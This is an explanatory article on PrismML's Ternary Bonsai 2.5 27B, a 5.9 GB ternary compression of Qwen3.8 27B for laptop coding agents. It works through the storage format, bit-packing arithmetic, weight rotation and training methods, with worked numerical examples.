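# Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B: PrismML's 5.9 GB model for coding and tool-using agents

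## What PrismML released and what it is built on

Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B is a language model that the California company PrismML released on 24 November 2026. It is a compressed version of Qwen3.8 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and takes up 5.9 GB, compared with about 54 GB for the original. PrismML intends it for agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through a task in many steps, running commands and opening files. The model is small enough to fit on an ordinary laptop, so the agent can work without a cloud service.

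"Ternary" refers to the three values, −1, 0 and +1, to which PrismML reduces almost every number in the model, and "27B" refers to the model's roughly 27 billion numbers. The base model is Qwen3.8 27B at its original precision, and PrismML measures the compressed model against it. The direct predecessor, Ternary Bonsai 2 27B (the "September model"), came out on 17 September 2026 and starts from the same base model.

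According to PrismML's release announcement, *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B*, the new model is much better than the September model at agentic coding, using tools over many turns and finishing tasks with many steps, with no increase in size. The company worked on how the model interprets tool output, whether it changes course after a failed step, and whether it still pursues the original goal late in a task. It also tried to reduce the September model's tendency to produce far too much reasoning text and get stuck in loops. PrismML reports that the new model scored 75.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software bugs, compared with 60.8 for the September model and 80.6 for the base model.

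PrismML also calls the model by far the strongest of its memory footprint for agentic work. That may well be true, but readers can't tell from the announcement's results table, because the only other model of about 6 GB in it is PrismML's own September model.

Most of the uses PrismML intends involve material that people would rather not upload: a coding assistant for a private repository, a document program that drafts summaries for someone to review, and a desktop assistant for weekly or monthly analysis. Two demonstration videos accompany the release. In one, the model reproduces and fixes a bug that a Python test had caught, and in the other, it rebuilds a web page from a screenshot.

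Anyone can download the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, modification and redistribution. The base model has the same licence, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Bonsai 2.5 bringt Coding-Agenten auf den Laptop* on the German news site KIberblick, so its terms don't prevent commercial products either. The model runs on NVIDIA and Intel graphics processors through llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers, and on Macs, iPhones and iPads through Apple's MLX software. Cornelißen lists three versions for llama.cpp, from 5.99 GB to 7.67 GB, which differ in how tightly they pack the same weights. Image input requires another file, because the 5.9 GB covers only the language model.

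### Weights, bits and gigabytes

A language model generates all its output, including essays and computer programs, one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, such as a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The model computes a score for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. Software uses those scores to pick one, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again.

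The calculation is a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers that the model multiplies by. Training starts with arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts them so that the scores fit real text better. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and together with the layout of the calculation they are the model. "Parameter" means nearly the same thing as "weight", and the parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size.

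Qwen, Alibaba's model team, documents Qwen3.8 27B in a model card, the page that describes a published model. The card gives a vocabulary of 248,320 entries and represents each token inside the model by 5,120 numbers. The table that turns tokens into numbers therefore holds 248,320 × 5,120, or about 1.27 billion, weights. The output layer, which turns numbers back into scores for tokens, has the same dimensions, so the two together hold about 2.5 billion weights, before counting any of the layers in between.

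Developers usually publish a model with 16 bits for each weight. A bit is a single 0 or 1, and eight of them make a byte, so each weight takes two bytes:

27 billion weights × 2 bytes = 54 billion bytes = 54 GB

Cornelißen gives the exact size of the base model, Qwen3.8 27B, as 53.8 GB, which corresponds to 26.9 billion weights. This size is a bigger problem for memory than for disk space. The model is dense, meaning that practically all of its weights are used to produce every token, so a computer has to hold them in fast memory and read through them again for each token. A laptop with 16 GB of memory cannot hold 54 GB of weights.

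The standard remedy is quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits than they had in training. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values but four bits only 16, so a 4-bit version rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels. At exactly four bits each, 27 billion weights would take up 13.5 GB. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) gives the size of a good 4-bit build as 18 GB, since such builds also store scaling factors and usually keep some sensitive parts at higher precision. PrismML considers that still too large for phones and most laptops. Its own format reduces the model from 53.8 GB to 5.93 GB, or 1.76 bits per weight.

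Rounding shifts every weight a little, which changes the scores of all candidate tokens. The same token usually still scores highest, but a different one can win when two scores were close. A changed token in a file name stops the file from opening, even though a changed adjective in an essay would do no harm.

### Agents and tool calls

A language model by itself can only produce text. To act on anything, it needs a harness, the program around it that supplies tools, instructions and limits. A tool call is a short piece of text in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs, such as a command that opens a file and the file's name. The harness recognises the format, runs the tool and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent is a model that repeats this loop until the task is finished or the harness reaches a limit.

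An agent repairing a failing test might first call a tool to run the test, which returns an error message with a line number. Further calls open the file, change a few lines and run the test again. If the test still fails, the model has to produce a different repair, but a weak agent tends to repeat the same one. The text grows with each step because every command, file and error message stays in the context, which is the set of tokens the model can draw on at once.

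In its July announcement, PrismML describes an agent task as hundreds of model calls, each feeding the next. Agents are therefore a harder test of a compressed model than chat is. A person who gets a slightly worse answer in a chat can ask again, but an agent that misreads an error message at step 12 builds steps 13 to 40 on the mistake. PrismML gives this compounding of small errors as the reason agents are so sensitive to any loss in quality.

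### The base model

Qwen released Qwen3.8 27B in August 2026, already pre-trained and post-trained. In pre-training, a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Post-training shapes its behaviour, including how it follows instructions and uses tools. Qwen advertises this generation as better at planning and at handling feedback from the environment. The model therefore already had much of what PrismML wants from an agent, and the difficulty was compressing it without losing those abilities.

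The network processes text through 64 layers in sequence. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Qwen uses three layers with linear attention (a design called Gated DeltaNet), then one with full attention, and repeats this pattern 16 times.

In a full-attention layer, the calculation for each new token uses stored data about every earlier token. This is precise, but the stored data, known as the KV cache, grows with the text, and so does the work per token. A linear-attention layer instead keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text and updates it with each new token. The work per token stays the same at token 200,000 as at token 200, but the summary cannot preserve every detail. With the three-to-one pattern, 48 of the 64 layers use linear attention, so only the other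 16 have a cache that grows. For an agent that accumulates file contents and error messages on a machine with little memory, this matters nearly as much as the size of the weights.

The context window holds up to 262,144 tokens (262K), or very roughly 200,000 English words, and Qwen describes a way to extend it to a million tokens. The base model also accepts images and video, which a separate vision encoder converts into the same kind of internal numbers as text. By default, the model works in "thinking" mode, writing out its reasoning before each answer, and keeps the reasoning from earlier turns in the context. Qwen recommends keeping this reasoning for agents because, it says, doing so makes decisions more consistent and avoids repeated work. Qwen also trained the model for multi-token prediction, which saves time by having a small extra layer draft several tokens ahead for the full model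 to check together.

PrismML does not change this design. Interfaze's *Ternary Bonsai 27B Mlx 2bit*, a copy of PrismML's model card for its first 27B model, lists the architecture as unchanged from the Qwen original. Cornelißen reports that 2.5 uses the same base model and storage format as in September and differs only in its post-training.

### PrismML and the earlier Bonsai models

PrismML grew out of a group of researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where its founder and chief executive, Babak Hassibi, is a professor. In the press release that made the company public in March, PrismML (2026) named Khosla Ventures and Cerberus Ventures as backers, along with grants of computing time from Google and Caltech. The November announcement adds continuing support from Samsung, which PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai* did not list in April. The company gives away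 its models but not the method behind them, and describes itself as built on proprietary Caltech intellectual property. It also offers to adapt the models to other firms' products and hardware.

Its language models have come out quickly, all of them in 2026:

- 31 March: 1-bit Bonsai, with two possible values per weight, in sizes of 8B, 4B and 1.7B. Starting point: Qwen3, at least for the 8B model.
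- 16 April: Ternary Bonsai, with three possible values, in the same sizes. Starting point: Qwen3.
- 14 July: Bonsai 27B, in a ternary version of 5.9 GB and a 1-bit version of 3.9 GB. Starting point: Qwen3.6 27B.
- 17 September: Ternary Bonsai 2 27B. Starting point: Qwen3.8 27B.
- 15 October: Ternary Bonsai 2 in sizes of 2B, 4B and 9B. Starting point: Qwen3.5.
- 24 November: Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B. Starting point: Qwen3.8 27B again.

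PrismML trained none of these models from scratch, although its early publicity could suggest otherwise. In its March press release, PrismML described models with "a native 1-bit structure" and training on Google's chips, but did not name a starting model. The claim that the 8B model uses the Qwen3 8B architecture comes from digifella's *PrismML*, a personal wiki. That is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with PrismML's later releases. PrismML names Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B as the bases for its April models in *Ternary Bonsai 8B gguf* and *Ternary Bonsai 4B gguf*, and it names the Qwen model in its announcements from July onwards.

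*Ternary Bonsai 2 27B* (2026), from the Korean PyTorch community PyTorchKR, contrasts Bonsai with BitNet, a line of research in which developers train a low-bit model from the start. Bonsai instead takes a pre-trained model that people already trust and changes how it represents its weights. This is far cheaper than pre-training a 27-billion-parameter model, but it makes PrismML dependent on Qwen's release schedule and makes Bonsai generations harder to compare. Between July and September, PrismML both improved its compression and switched to a stronger base model, so either change could explain a higher score in September. Between September and November, the base model and storage format stayed the same, so any difference between the two versions' scores under the same test conditions comes from PrismML's retraining.

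## How a weight is stored in less than two bits

Ternary Bonsai 2.5 stores two kinds of number: a digit for every weight, which is −1, 0 or +1, and a scale for every group of 128 weights. The scale is an ordinary 16-bit number. To get a weight back, the software multiplies its digit by the scale of its group:

w_i = s_g · t_i, where t_i is −1, 0 or +1

Here w_i is the i-th weight, t_i is its digit, and s_g is the scale of its group, g. Each weight in a group can only be −s_g, 0 or +s_g. Scales differ between groups, so a layer still contains weights of many sizes. PyTorchKR explains that the formula describes the weights after a rotation, a change of coordinates that spreads out extreme values.

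### Eight weights by hand

As a small example, suppose training produced the group of eight weights in the first column below. A simple way to choose the scale is to average the sizes of the weights that will not become zero. Those sizes are 0.020, 0.034, 0.046, 0.028 and 0.037, so the scale is 0.033. Any weight whose size is less than half the scale (0.0165) becomes 0, and the others become +1 or −1 according to their sign.

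| Original weight | Stored digit | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | +1 | 0.033 | +0.013 |
| −0.034 | −1 | −0.033 | +0.001 |
| 0.004 | 0 | 0 | −0.004 |
| 0.046 | +1 | 0.033 | −0.013 |
| −0.009 | 0 | 0 | +0.009 |
| −0.028 | −1 | −0.033 | −0.005 |
| 0.013 | 0 | 0 | −0.013 |
| 0.037 | +1 | 0.033 | −0.004 |

These errors average 0.008, a third of the average size of the original weights. The first and fourth weights have become the same number, although one was more than twice the other. A 4-bit format could place a level about every 0.0066 across the same range and keep every error below 0.0034.

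The errors in the table affect the model's calculation less than their sizes suggest, because a layer multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the results, so errors of opposite sign partly cancel. If all eight inputs were 1, the original weights would contribute 0.049 to the sum and the restored ones 0.033, a difference of 0.016. Ignoring their signs, the eight errors add up to 0.062. Cancellation isn't guaranteed, and plain rounding is the crudest way to choose the digits.

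Having zero as a third value reduces the rounding error. PrismML's 1-bit models have only −1 and +1, so even the weight of 0.004 would have to be stored at the full scale. With the best single scale for that format, 0.024, the average error in this group would be 0.012, about 60% more than with three values.

### From 1.71 bits to 1.75

A sequence of n ternary digits can take 3ⁿ different forms, and b bits can distinguish 2ᵇ. Storing the digits therefore takes at least n × log₂(3) bits, or about 1.585 bits each. For a full group of 128 digits that comes to 203 bits. The scale adds another 16 bits, which the whole group shares:

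log₂(3) + 16/128 = 1.585 + 0.125 ≈ 1.71 bits per weight

The scales add an eighth of a bit per weight. The model has about 210 million of them, and they occupy 0.42 GB, or 7% of the total, so group size is a compromise. Groups of 64 would let each scale fit its weights more closely but would double the space the scales take up. Groups of 256 would halve that space but loosen the fit.

No practical file gets down to 1.71 bits per weight, because computers read memory in whole bytes and need to unpack the digits quickly. *How to pack ternary numbers in 8-bit bytes* (Compilade, 2024) compares the options for small blocks. One digit needs two bits. Three digits fit into five bits, at 1.67 bits each, and four into seven, at 1.75. Five digits fit into one byte, because they have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations and a byte has 256 values. That is 1.6 bits per digit, about 1% above the theoretical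 minimum.

The packing treats the five digits as one number in base 3. The first five digits in the table above are +1, −1, 0, +1, 0. Adding 1 to each, to get rid of the minus signs, gives 2, 0, 1, 2, 1, and

2×81 + 0×27 + 1×9 + 2×3 + 1 = 178

Unpacking 178 by repeatedly dividing by 3 and keeping the remainders requires whole-number division, which the instructions that process many numbers at once usually lack. Compilade does the slow division only once, when someone creates the file, and stores a rescaled number, 178 × 256/243, rounded up to 188. Multiplying 188 by 3 gives 564, which is 2 × 256 with 52 left over, so the first digit is 2. Multiplying 52 by 3 gives 156, which is less than 256, so the second digit is 0. Three more multiplications produce 1, 2 and 1.

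A group of 128 does not divide evenly by five. It fills 25 bytes and leaves three digits, which need a 26th byte to themselves. That raises the cost of the digits from 1.6 to 1.625 bits, the figure that Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, gives for the prevailing format. With two bytes for the scale, a group takes up:

26 + 2 = 28 bytes = 224 bits, and 224/128 = 1.75 bits per weight

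PrismML calls its tightly packed format PTQ1_0, and KIberblick's *Bonsai 2 27B* (2026) lists it at exactly 1.75 bits per weight. None of Compilade's other block sizes would produce that figure with groups of 128 and a 16-bit scale. PrismML therefore very probably packs five digits into each byte, although this is inferred from the format's size, not from PrismML's code.

The lower limit of 1.585 bits holds only if −1, 0 and +1 are equally common. Dubey counted the digits in 29 ternary models and found that zeros made up as much as 51.5% of the weights. The paper proposes a layout that uses one bit to mark whether each weight is zero and a second bit to store the sign of each nonzero weight. If z is the share of zeros, the layout uses an average of 2 − z bits per weight, or 1.485 bits for the model with the most zeros. It takes less space than packing five digits into a byte when more than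 37.5% of the weights are zero, as they were in 26 of the 29 models. If 51.5% of Bonsai's weights were zero, the layout would shrink the model by nearly half a gigabyte without changing any weights.

### The weights that stay at 16 bits

The packed rate of 1.75 bits is slightly below the 1.76 that PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* gives for the September model. The difference comes from a small number of weights that PrismML neither rotates nor converts to ternary. PyTorchKR reproduces the list from PrismML's September technical paper:

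| Part of the network | Weights at higher precision | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Two small projections in each linear-attention layer, part of the path that updates its running summary | 23,592,960 | 0.0878% |
| Short convolutions in the same layers | 1,966,080 | 0.0073% |
| Decay, time-step and normalisation values in the same layers | 10,752 | 0.00004% |
| Normalisation before and after attention, and at the end of the network | 660,480 | 0.0025% |
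| Normalisation inside the full-attention layers | 8,192 | 0.00003% |
| Total | 26,238,464 | 0.0976% |

Nine tenths of these weights are in the two projections. PrismML probably left the projections uncompressed because a linear-attention layer carries its summary forward from token to token, so an error in updating the summary can persist, while most other errors affect one token's calculation at a time. Normalisation weights, which rescale the numbers passing between parts of the network, are so few that compressing them would save almost nothing.

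At two bytes each, the exceptions take up 52 MB. The average over the whole language model is then:

0.999024 × 1.75 + 0.000976 × 16 ≈ 1.76 bits per weight

Of the model's 26.9 billion weights, 26.87 billion are ternary and take up 5.88 GB at 1.75 bits each. The remaining weights add 52 MB, which brings the total to 5.93 GB, the size PrismML published. With ideal packing, the average would be 1.72 bits and the total about 5.8 GB, so storing the weights in whole bytes adds only 0.13 GB.

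Version 2.5 has the same average and total, so its exceptions must take up about as much space. The simplest explanation is that PrismML kept the same list. But swapping parts of similar size would leave the totals about the same, and adding a few million 16-bit weights might not change the rounded figure of 5.93 GB.

Everything else in the language model is ternary, including the token table and the output layer. These two parts have 2.5 billion weights, which take up 0.56 GB at 1.75 bits each. At 16 bits, they would take up 5.1 GB, nearly as much as the entire compressed model.

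In July, PrismML advertised its first 27B model as having "no higher-precision escape hatches", although the model card mentioned a negligible remainder of normalisation and scale parameters at higher precision. The September list departs slightly from that claim, as the items on it take up less than 1% of the file.

These figures exclude the image encoder. For the July model, PrismML counted about 0.46 billion weights in the encoder and offered it as a 0.93 GB file at 16 bits or a 0.63 GB file at 4-bit precision. At four bits per weight, the smaller file would need only 0.23 GB, but PrismML placed the 4-bit values in a container designed for 8-bit ones. PrismML's *Bonsai 27B*, the documentation for the same model, also describes the encoder as 4-bit, but it names a different rounding method and says that images add about 0.9 GiB, which is the size of the 16-bit file. An encoder of similar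 size would bring version 2.5 to between 6.6 and 6.9 GB. The software can wait to load the encoder until an image arrives, so text-only work doesn't require the extra memory.

### Three files with the same weights

The three llama.cpp files that Cornelißen lists for version 2.5 are, from smallest to largest, PTQ1_0, PQ2_0 and Q2_0. The two larger formats give each digit a slot of two bits, which is wasteful but much simpler to unpack. PrismML documented this encoding with its 8B model in April. A slot holds a code q of 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the software computes

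w = (q − 1) × scale

so that codes 0, 1 and 2 stand for −1, 0 and +1. The fourth code would stand for +2, and no ternary weight uses it. A group of 128 weights needs 32 bytes of codes and two bytes for the scale, 34 bytes in all, which is 2.125 bits per weight.

The remaining difference, between PQ2_0 and Q2_0, fits a change in group size. The ordinary Q2_0 format in llama.cpp has one scale for every 64 weights, not 128. PrismML already published a version of its July model in that layout, and produced it by writing each scale twice. The copy adds two bytes to every 128 weights and no information. Applied to version 2.5, these layouts give the following sizes:

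| File | Bytes for 128 digits | Bytes for scales | Bits per ternary weight | Calculated size | Listed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTQ1_0 | 26 | 2 | 1.75 | 5.93 GB | 5.99 GB |
| PQ2_0 | 32 | 2 | 2.125 | 7.19 GB | 7.25 GB |
| Q2_0 | 32 | 4 | 2.25 | 7.61 GB | 7.67 GB |

The calculated sizes include the 52 MB of exceptions. All three listed files are 0.06 GB larger than calculated, which is good evidence that the three layouts are right. The excess must be something that all three files store in the same form. It could include the vocabulary, and storing the exceptions at 32 bits instead of 16 would account for 52 MB of it.

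All three files contain the same digits and scales, so a larger file is not a better model. It takes up to 1.7 GB more memory, and the reason to choose it is compatibility or speed on a particular machine. The ready-made llama.cpp commands on the download page, PrismML's *Ternary-Bonsai-2.5-27B-GGUF*, specify Q2_0, the largest file, so it is easy to end up with it by accident.

Apple's MLX software stores two 16-bit numbers per group, a scale and an offset, and computes each weight as code × scale + offset. Ternary weights don't need a separate offset, but the file still has to contain one. Setting it to minus the scale turns the codes 0, 1 and 2 into minus the scale, zero and the scale. Each group again takes 36 bytes, or 2.25 bits per weight. Interfaze's copy of the July model card lists the MLX download at 8.49 GB, including the image encoder.

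### When the small file arrived

In July, PrismML announced its first ternary 27B model as 5.9 GB, but nobody could download a file of that size. That was the ideal size, at 1.71 bits per weight. PrismML's model card also gave a deployed size of about 7.2 GB, and explained that the available software stored each digit in a 2-bit slot.

The 5.9 GB file dates from September, when PrismML introduced PTQ1_0. The smallest download shrank from 7.17 GB to just under 6 GB between July and November, a change that the generations' headline sizes don't show. The larger packing remained in use, and the outside tester Bartlett (2026) ran the September model from a 7.2 GB file in *Bonsai 2 vs Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 3090*.

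PrismML lists the July file as 6.66 GiB in its documentation and about 7.2 GB on its model card. The figures differ because a GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a GB.

### What other builds call "2-bit"

Names of compressed models usually leave out the scales and exceptions. According to PyTorchKR, builds known as "2-bit" really use between 2.2 and 2.8 bits per weight. PrismML's July card gives examples with true averages:

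| Build | Name | True bits per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B, IQ2_XXS | "2-bit" | 2.8 | 9.4 GB |
| Gemma 4 31B, Q2_K_XL | "2-bit" | 3.0 | 11.8 GB |
| Qwen3.6 27B, Q4_K_XL | "4-bit" | 5.2 | 17.6 GB |
| Gemma 4 31B, QAT | "4-bit" | 6.0 | 23.3 GB |

The "2-bit" version of Qwen3.6 27B is 9.4 GB, over 50% larger than the 5.93 GB Bonsai. At exactly two bits per weight, its 27 billion weights would take up only 6.75 GB. PrismML is right that comparing models by file size is fairer than comparing them by nominal bit count. The extra bits in such builds store some parts of the network more accurately, but benchmarks are needed to judge whether that accuracy is worth the space.

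PrismML's own labels have the same weakness. Its documentation calls the July model "1.58-bit", but the file listed with it uses 2.125 bits per weight, a third more. The Q2_0 file of version 2.5 uses 2.25 bits per weight, which is within the range PyTorchKR gives for ordinary "2-bit" builds, but its extra space holds only unused codes and duplicate scales.

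## How a trained model is converted to three values

In the eight-weight example, the scale was the average size of the larger weights, and any weight smaller than half the scale became zero. For those eight weights, this rule gives the smallest possible sum of squared errors. Minimising that sum makes sense because the expected squared error of a layer's output is proportional to it when the inputs are similar in size and unrelated to each other.

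### Choosing the scale and the threshold

For any given set of digits, this scale has the smallest squared error:

s = Σ wᵢtᵢ / Σ tᵢ²

Each nonzero digit has the same sign as its weight, so the top of the fraction adds up the sizes of the weights that stay nonzero, and the bottom counts them. The best scale is simply their average. If k weights stay nonzero, the remaining squared error is:

E = Σ wᵢ² − k·s²

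For a given k, the error is smallest when the k largest weights keep their signs and the rest become zero. A program can therefore sort the group by size and try every k, which takes only 128 attempts for a full group. These are the results for the eight weights:

| Nonzero weights (k) | Best scale | Squared error (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046 | 3,975 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 2,647 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 1,528 |
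| 4 | 0.036 | 835 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 646 |
| 6 | 0.030 | 810 |
| 7 | 0.027 | 1,095 |
| 8 | 0.024 | 1,531 |

The last row has no zeros, so it corresponds to PrismML's 1-bit format. The best row has five nonzero weights, and its threshold can be anywhere between 0.013 and 0.020. That range must include half the scale, 0.0165, because a weight below that is closer to zero than to the scale.

In this small group, the error is 11% of the sum of the squared weights. A group of 128 has to share one scale among many more weights and usually does worse. If the weights follow a bell curve, the best evenly spaced levels give these errors:

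| Levels | Bits per digit | Squared error, share of total | Typical error in a layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 1.2% | 11% |
| 8 | 3 | 3.7% | 19% |
| 4 | 2 | 12% | 34% |
| 3 | 1.58 | 19% | 44% |
| 2 | 1 | 36% | 60% |

The last column is the square root of the one before it, again assuming unrelated inputs. With three levels, each layer's output would be off by almost half its usual size, and this model has 64 layers, so rounding alone is very unlikely to produce a usable model.

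### One extreme weight

The error can be larger if a group contains an outlier. Suppose the fourth of the eight weights were 0.120 instead of 0.046. The best choice would then be a scale of 0.120 with the other seven weights set to zero, and the squared error would rise from 646 to 3,975 millionths. Keeping five weights nonzero would give a scale of 0.048 and an even larger error of 6,951 millionths, mostly because the outlier would shrink from 0.120 to 0.048.

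A single outlier has less influence in a full group. If the other 127 weights follow a bell curve, setting them all to zero is the best choice only when the outlier is at least roughly 12 times their standard deviation. With a smaller outlier, most of the error falls on the outlier itself. For example, a weight of eight standard deviations is reconstructed as about a sixth of its original value.

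### Rotating the weights first

In September, PrismML began to rotate the weights before rounding them. PyTorchKR gives the formula:

R = (1/√n) · Hₙ · S, with n = 1024

S flips the signs of some of the numbers. Hₙ is a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. The table for n = 4 is:

```
+1  +1  +1  +1
+1  −1  +1  −1
+1  +1  −1  −1
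+1  −1  −1  +1
```

Take four weights, 0.06, 0.02, 0.02 and −0.02, and ignore the sign flips for now. Each rotated weight is half the sum of the four originals, after multiplying them by the signs in one row of the table:

- (0.06 + 0.02 + 0.02 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.04
- (0.06 − 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.04
- (0.06 + 0.02 − 0.02 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.04
- (0.06 − 0.02 − 0.02 − 0.02) / 2 = 0

The original four weights don't fit a ternary format well. A scale of 0.06 rounds the three small weights to zero, while a scale of 0.03 halves the large weight and makes the small ones 50% too big. In both cases, the total squared error is 25% of the sum of the squared weights. The rotated weights fit exactly, with a scale of 0.04 and the digits +1, +1, +1 and 0.

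Real weights are never this convenient, and rotation can also make them harder to round. For example, the same table turns 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 and 0 into 0.06, 0.02, 0.02 and −0.02. Rotation helps on balance because each rotated weight combines many original weights, and a sum of many unrelated numbers tends towards a bell curve even if some of them are outliers. In a block of 1,024, each original weight contributes only 1/32 of its size to any rotated weight. The block also spans eight groups of 128, so rotation spreads an outlier across all eight instead of leaving it in one.

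The possible gain from rotation is limited. For weights that follow a Laplace distribution, a common model of data with more extreme values than a bell curve, the best three levels leave an error of 26%. A rotation that turned these weights into a perfect bell curve would reduce the error to 19%. Rotation would not reduce the error for weights that already followed a bell curve.

The sign flips keep the table from creating a new outlier when all the weights in a block are slightly too positive. Without the flips, the first row of the table would add up that shared excess, producing a value with 32 times the excess of a single weight. Flipping about half the signs beforehand makes the excess mostly cancel.

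### Why the output stays the same, and what it costs

Before rounding, the rotation has no effect on a layer's output, provided that the inputs go through the same rotation. Rotating and then rotating back restores the original numbers, which in matrix notation is RᵀR = I. For a layer with weights W and inputs x, therefore:

W·x = (W·Rᵀ)·(R·x)

With the inputs 1, 2, 0 and 1, the four original weights produce 0.06 + 0.04 + 0 − 0.02 = 0.08. The rotated inputs are 2, −1, 1 and 0, and the rotated weights produce 0.08 − 0.04 + 0.04 + 0, which is also 0.08. Rounding the original weights without rotating them would have given 0.06 with either scale.

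The file holds the rotated weights, so whenever the model runs, the software has to either rotate the inputs to match or rotate the weights back. Otherwise the output would be nonsense. Rotating the inputs takes much less arithmetic. A fast method replaces the full table with ten rounds of additions and subtractions, which makes 10,240 operations for a block of 1,024 inputs. A layer with 5,120 inputs has five blocks and needs 51,200 operations. Multiplying those inputs by a matrix with 5,120 outputs takes 26 million multiplications, so the rotation adds about 0.2% to the arithmetic. It may add more than that to the running time, because the processor also has to move the numbers and start an extra operation.

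It is hard to tell how much the rotation improved the September model. PrismML's model retained 95% of its base model's average score in July and 98.2% in September, but PyTorchKR warns that the two figures come from different base models and sets of tests. PrismML also began to keep some sensitive weights at 16 bits. Its list of September changes includes the stronger base model, the higher retention and the improved abilities, but not the rotation. Only a comparison of the same base model with and without the rotation would show its effect.

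### Training with three values from the start

Rotation still leaves an error of around 19%, so a developer needs another way to protect the model's abilities. One option is to train a low-bit model from the start, as BitNet does. Microsoft researchers introduced BitNet in 2023 with two possible values for each weight, and a 2024 version added zero as the third.

BitNet uses rounded weights in its calculations throughout training, so the network never comes to depend on differences between weights that are too fine for the final format to store. But the method doesn't help with a model that has already been trained, such as Qwen's.

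### Conversion without further training

The conversion method that takes the least computation is to calculate the digits and scales directly from the finished model, without any training. Researchers call this post-training quantization. The name is confusing because "post-training" here means only that the conversion happens after training, but elsewhere in the field it means further training that shapes a model's behaviour.

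*PT2-LLM* (2025) describes a method of this kind for ternary weights. It first fits the three levels to the weights to minimise the rounding error, much as in the table for eight weights. Then it adjusts the levels to bring each layer's output closer to that of the full-precision layer.

The adjustment matters because inputs differ in size. Suppose that two weights, 0.02 and 0.04, both have the digit +1, and that the first usually meets inputs ten times as large as the second. Minimising the weight error gives a scale of 0.03. If the inputs are unrelated, minimising the output error means weighting each weight by its squared input:

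s = (100 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.04) / 101 ≈ 0.020

The scale now fits the first weight almost perfectly and the second badly, which is the right choice for the output. This example is simplified; a real method also has to handle inputs that rise and fall together.

*PT2-LLM* handles outliers by reordering the columns of each weight matrix to group similar ones, whereas a rotation mixes unlike weights. In experiments on Meta's LLaMA models, the method was competitive with the best 2-bit conversion methods, used less memory, and made the models faster. The tests included seven sets of questions that the models answered without worked examples. Such questions can fail to reveal serious damage, as PrismML's measurements of a 2-bit model show below.

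### Training through the rounding step

A third option is to continue training a finished model while rounding its weights, so that the remaining weights can adapt to the rounding errors. For each weight, training calculates a gradient, which shows how a tiny increase would affect the model's error, and then moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. But a tiny change to a weight almost never changes the digit it rounds to, so the true gradient through the rounding step is zero nearly everywhere and training would make no progress.

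The usual solution is to keep a full-precision copy of every weight during training. The model calculates its output with the rounded weights, and the training program applies the resulting gradients to the full-precision copy as if there had been no rounding. This is called a straight-through estimator.

Suppose a group has a scale of 0.033 and one of its weights is 0.0160 in the full-precision copy. That is below the threshold of 0.0165, so the model uses 0. If each gradient update adds 0.0002, the weight in the copy reaches 0.0166 after three steps. The digit then becomes +1, and the weight that the model uses jumps from 0 to 0.033. This jump is much larger than the 0.0006 change in the copy, but later steps can correct for it by adjusting other weights. After training, the developer discards the full-precision copy and keeps only the digits and scales.

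Training this way needs much more memory than running the finished model. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per weight to store the copy, the gradients and the running averages that control the step size. For 27 billion weights, that comes to about 430 GB, spread over several data-centre processors.

The base model can also serve as a teacher. In this method, called distillation, a model learns to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gives to possible next tokens, whereas in ordinary training it learns only from the token that came next in a text. After "The test failed with an", for example, the teacher might give "error" 60%, "exception" 30% and "assertion" 10%. The text contains only one of these words, but the probabilities show that the other two are also reasonable.

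A standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p · ln(p/q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the compressed model's. If the compressed model gives the three words 50%, 20% and 30%, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.3 × ln(1.5) + 0.1 × ln(1/3), or about 0.12. Identical probabilities give zero. Distillation suits compression particularly well because the aim is to restore the original model's behaviour. The teacher can provide probabilities for any text, so the developer doesn't need the original training data.

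### What PrismML discloses

PrismML has published the storage format, the formula for the rotation and the list of weights that stay at 16 bits. Its July and November announcements refer readers to its technical papers for the process that produces the digits. The *Technical references* page of PrismML's documentation describes the July paper as covering the "training approach", so the method seems to involve some kind of training, not just rounding the weights.

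Neither announcement explains how PrismML chooses the digits, what text it trains on or how much computing power it uses. The July announcement adds only that the method is "architecture-agnostic", meaning it should work on other network designs.

PrismML's scores also suggest further training. In September, the compressed model scored 82.66 for following instructions, compared with 81.25 for the base model. Rounding errors have no obvious way to improve a model, although a difference this small could be chance. The size of the quality gap between Bonsai and ordinary 2-bit conversions is better evidence of further training. If that training used distillation, the base model would be the natural teacher. PrismML used distillation in July to train a small helper model that speeds up text generation, but its use for the compression itself is a guess.

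Cornelißen reports that only the post-training changed in the November release. The announcement is compatible with two ways of doing this. PrismML could have trained Qwen3.8 27B at full precision and then converted it again, in which case the conversion could have damaged some of the new skills. Or it could have continued training the ternary model through the rounding step, so that the model learned the skills with its rounding errors already present.

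### Does quality collapse below four bits?

In July, PrismML claimed that conventional low-bit methods collapse below four bits. According to PyTorchKR's summary of the argument, the decline is abrupt, and reasoning becomes unstable and tool calls are malformed even though short conversations still look normal. If that is right, people could easily choose a badly damaged model without noticing.

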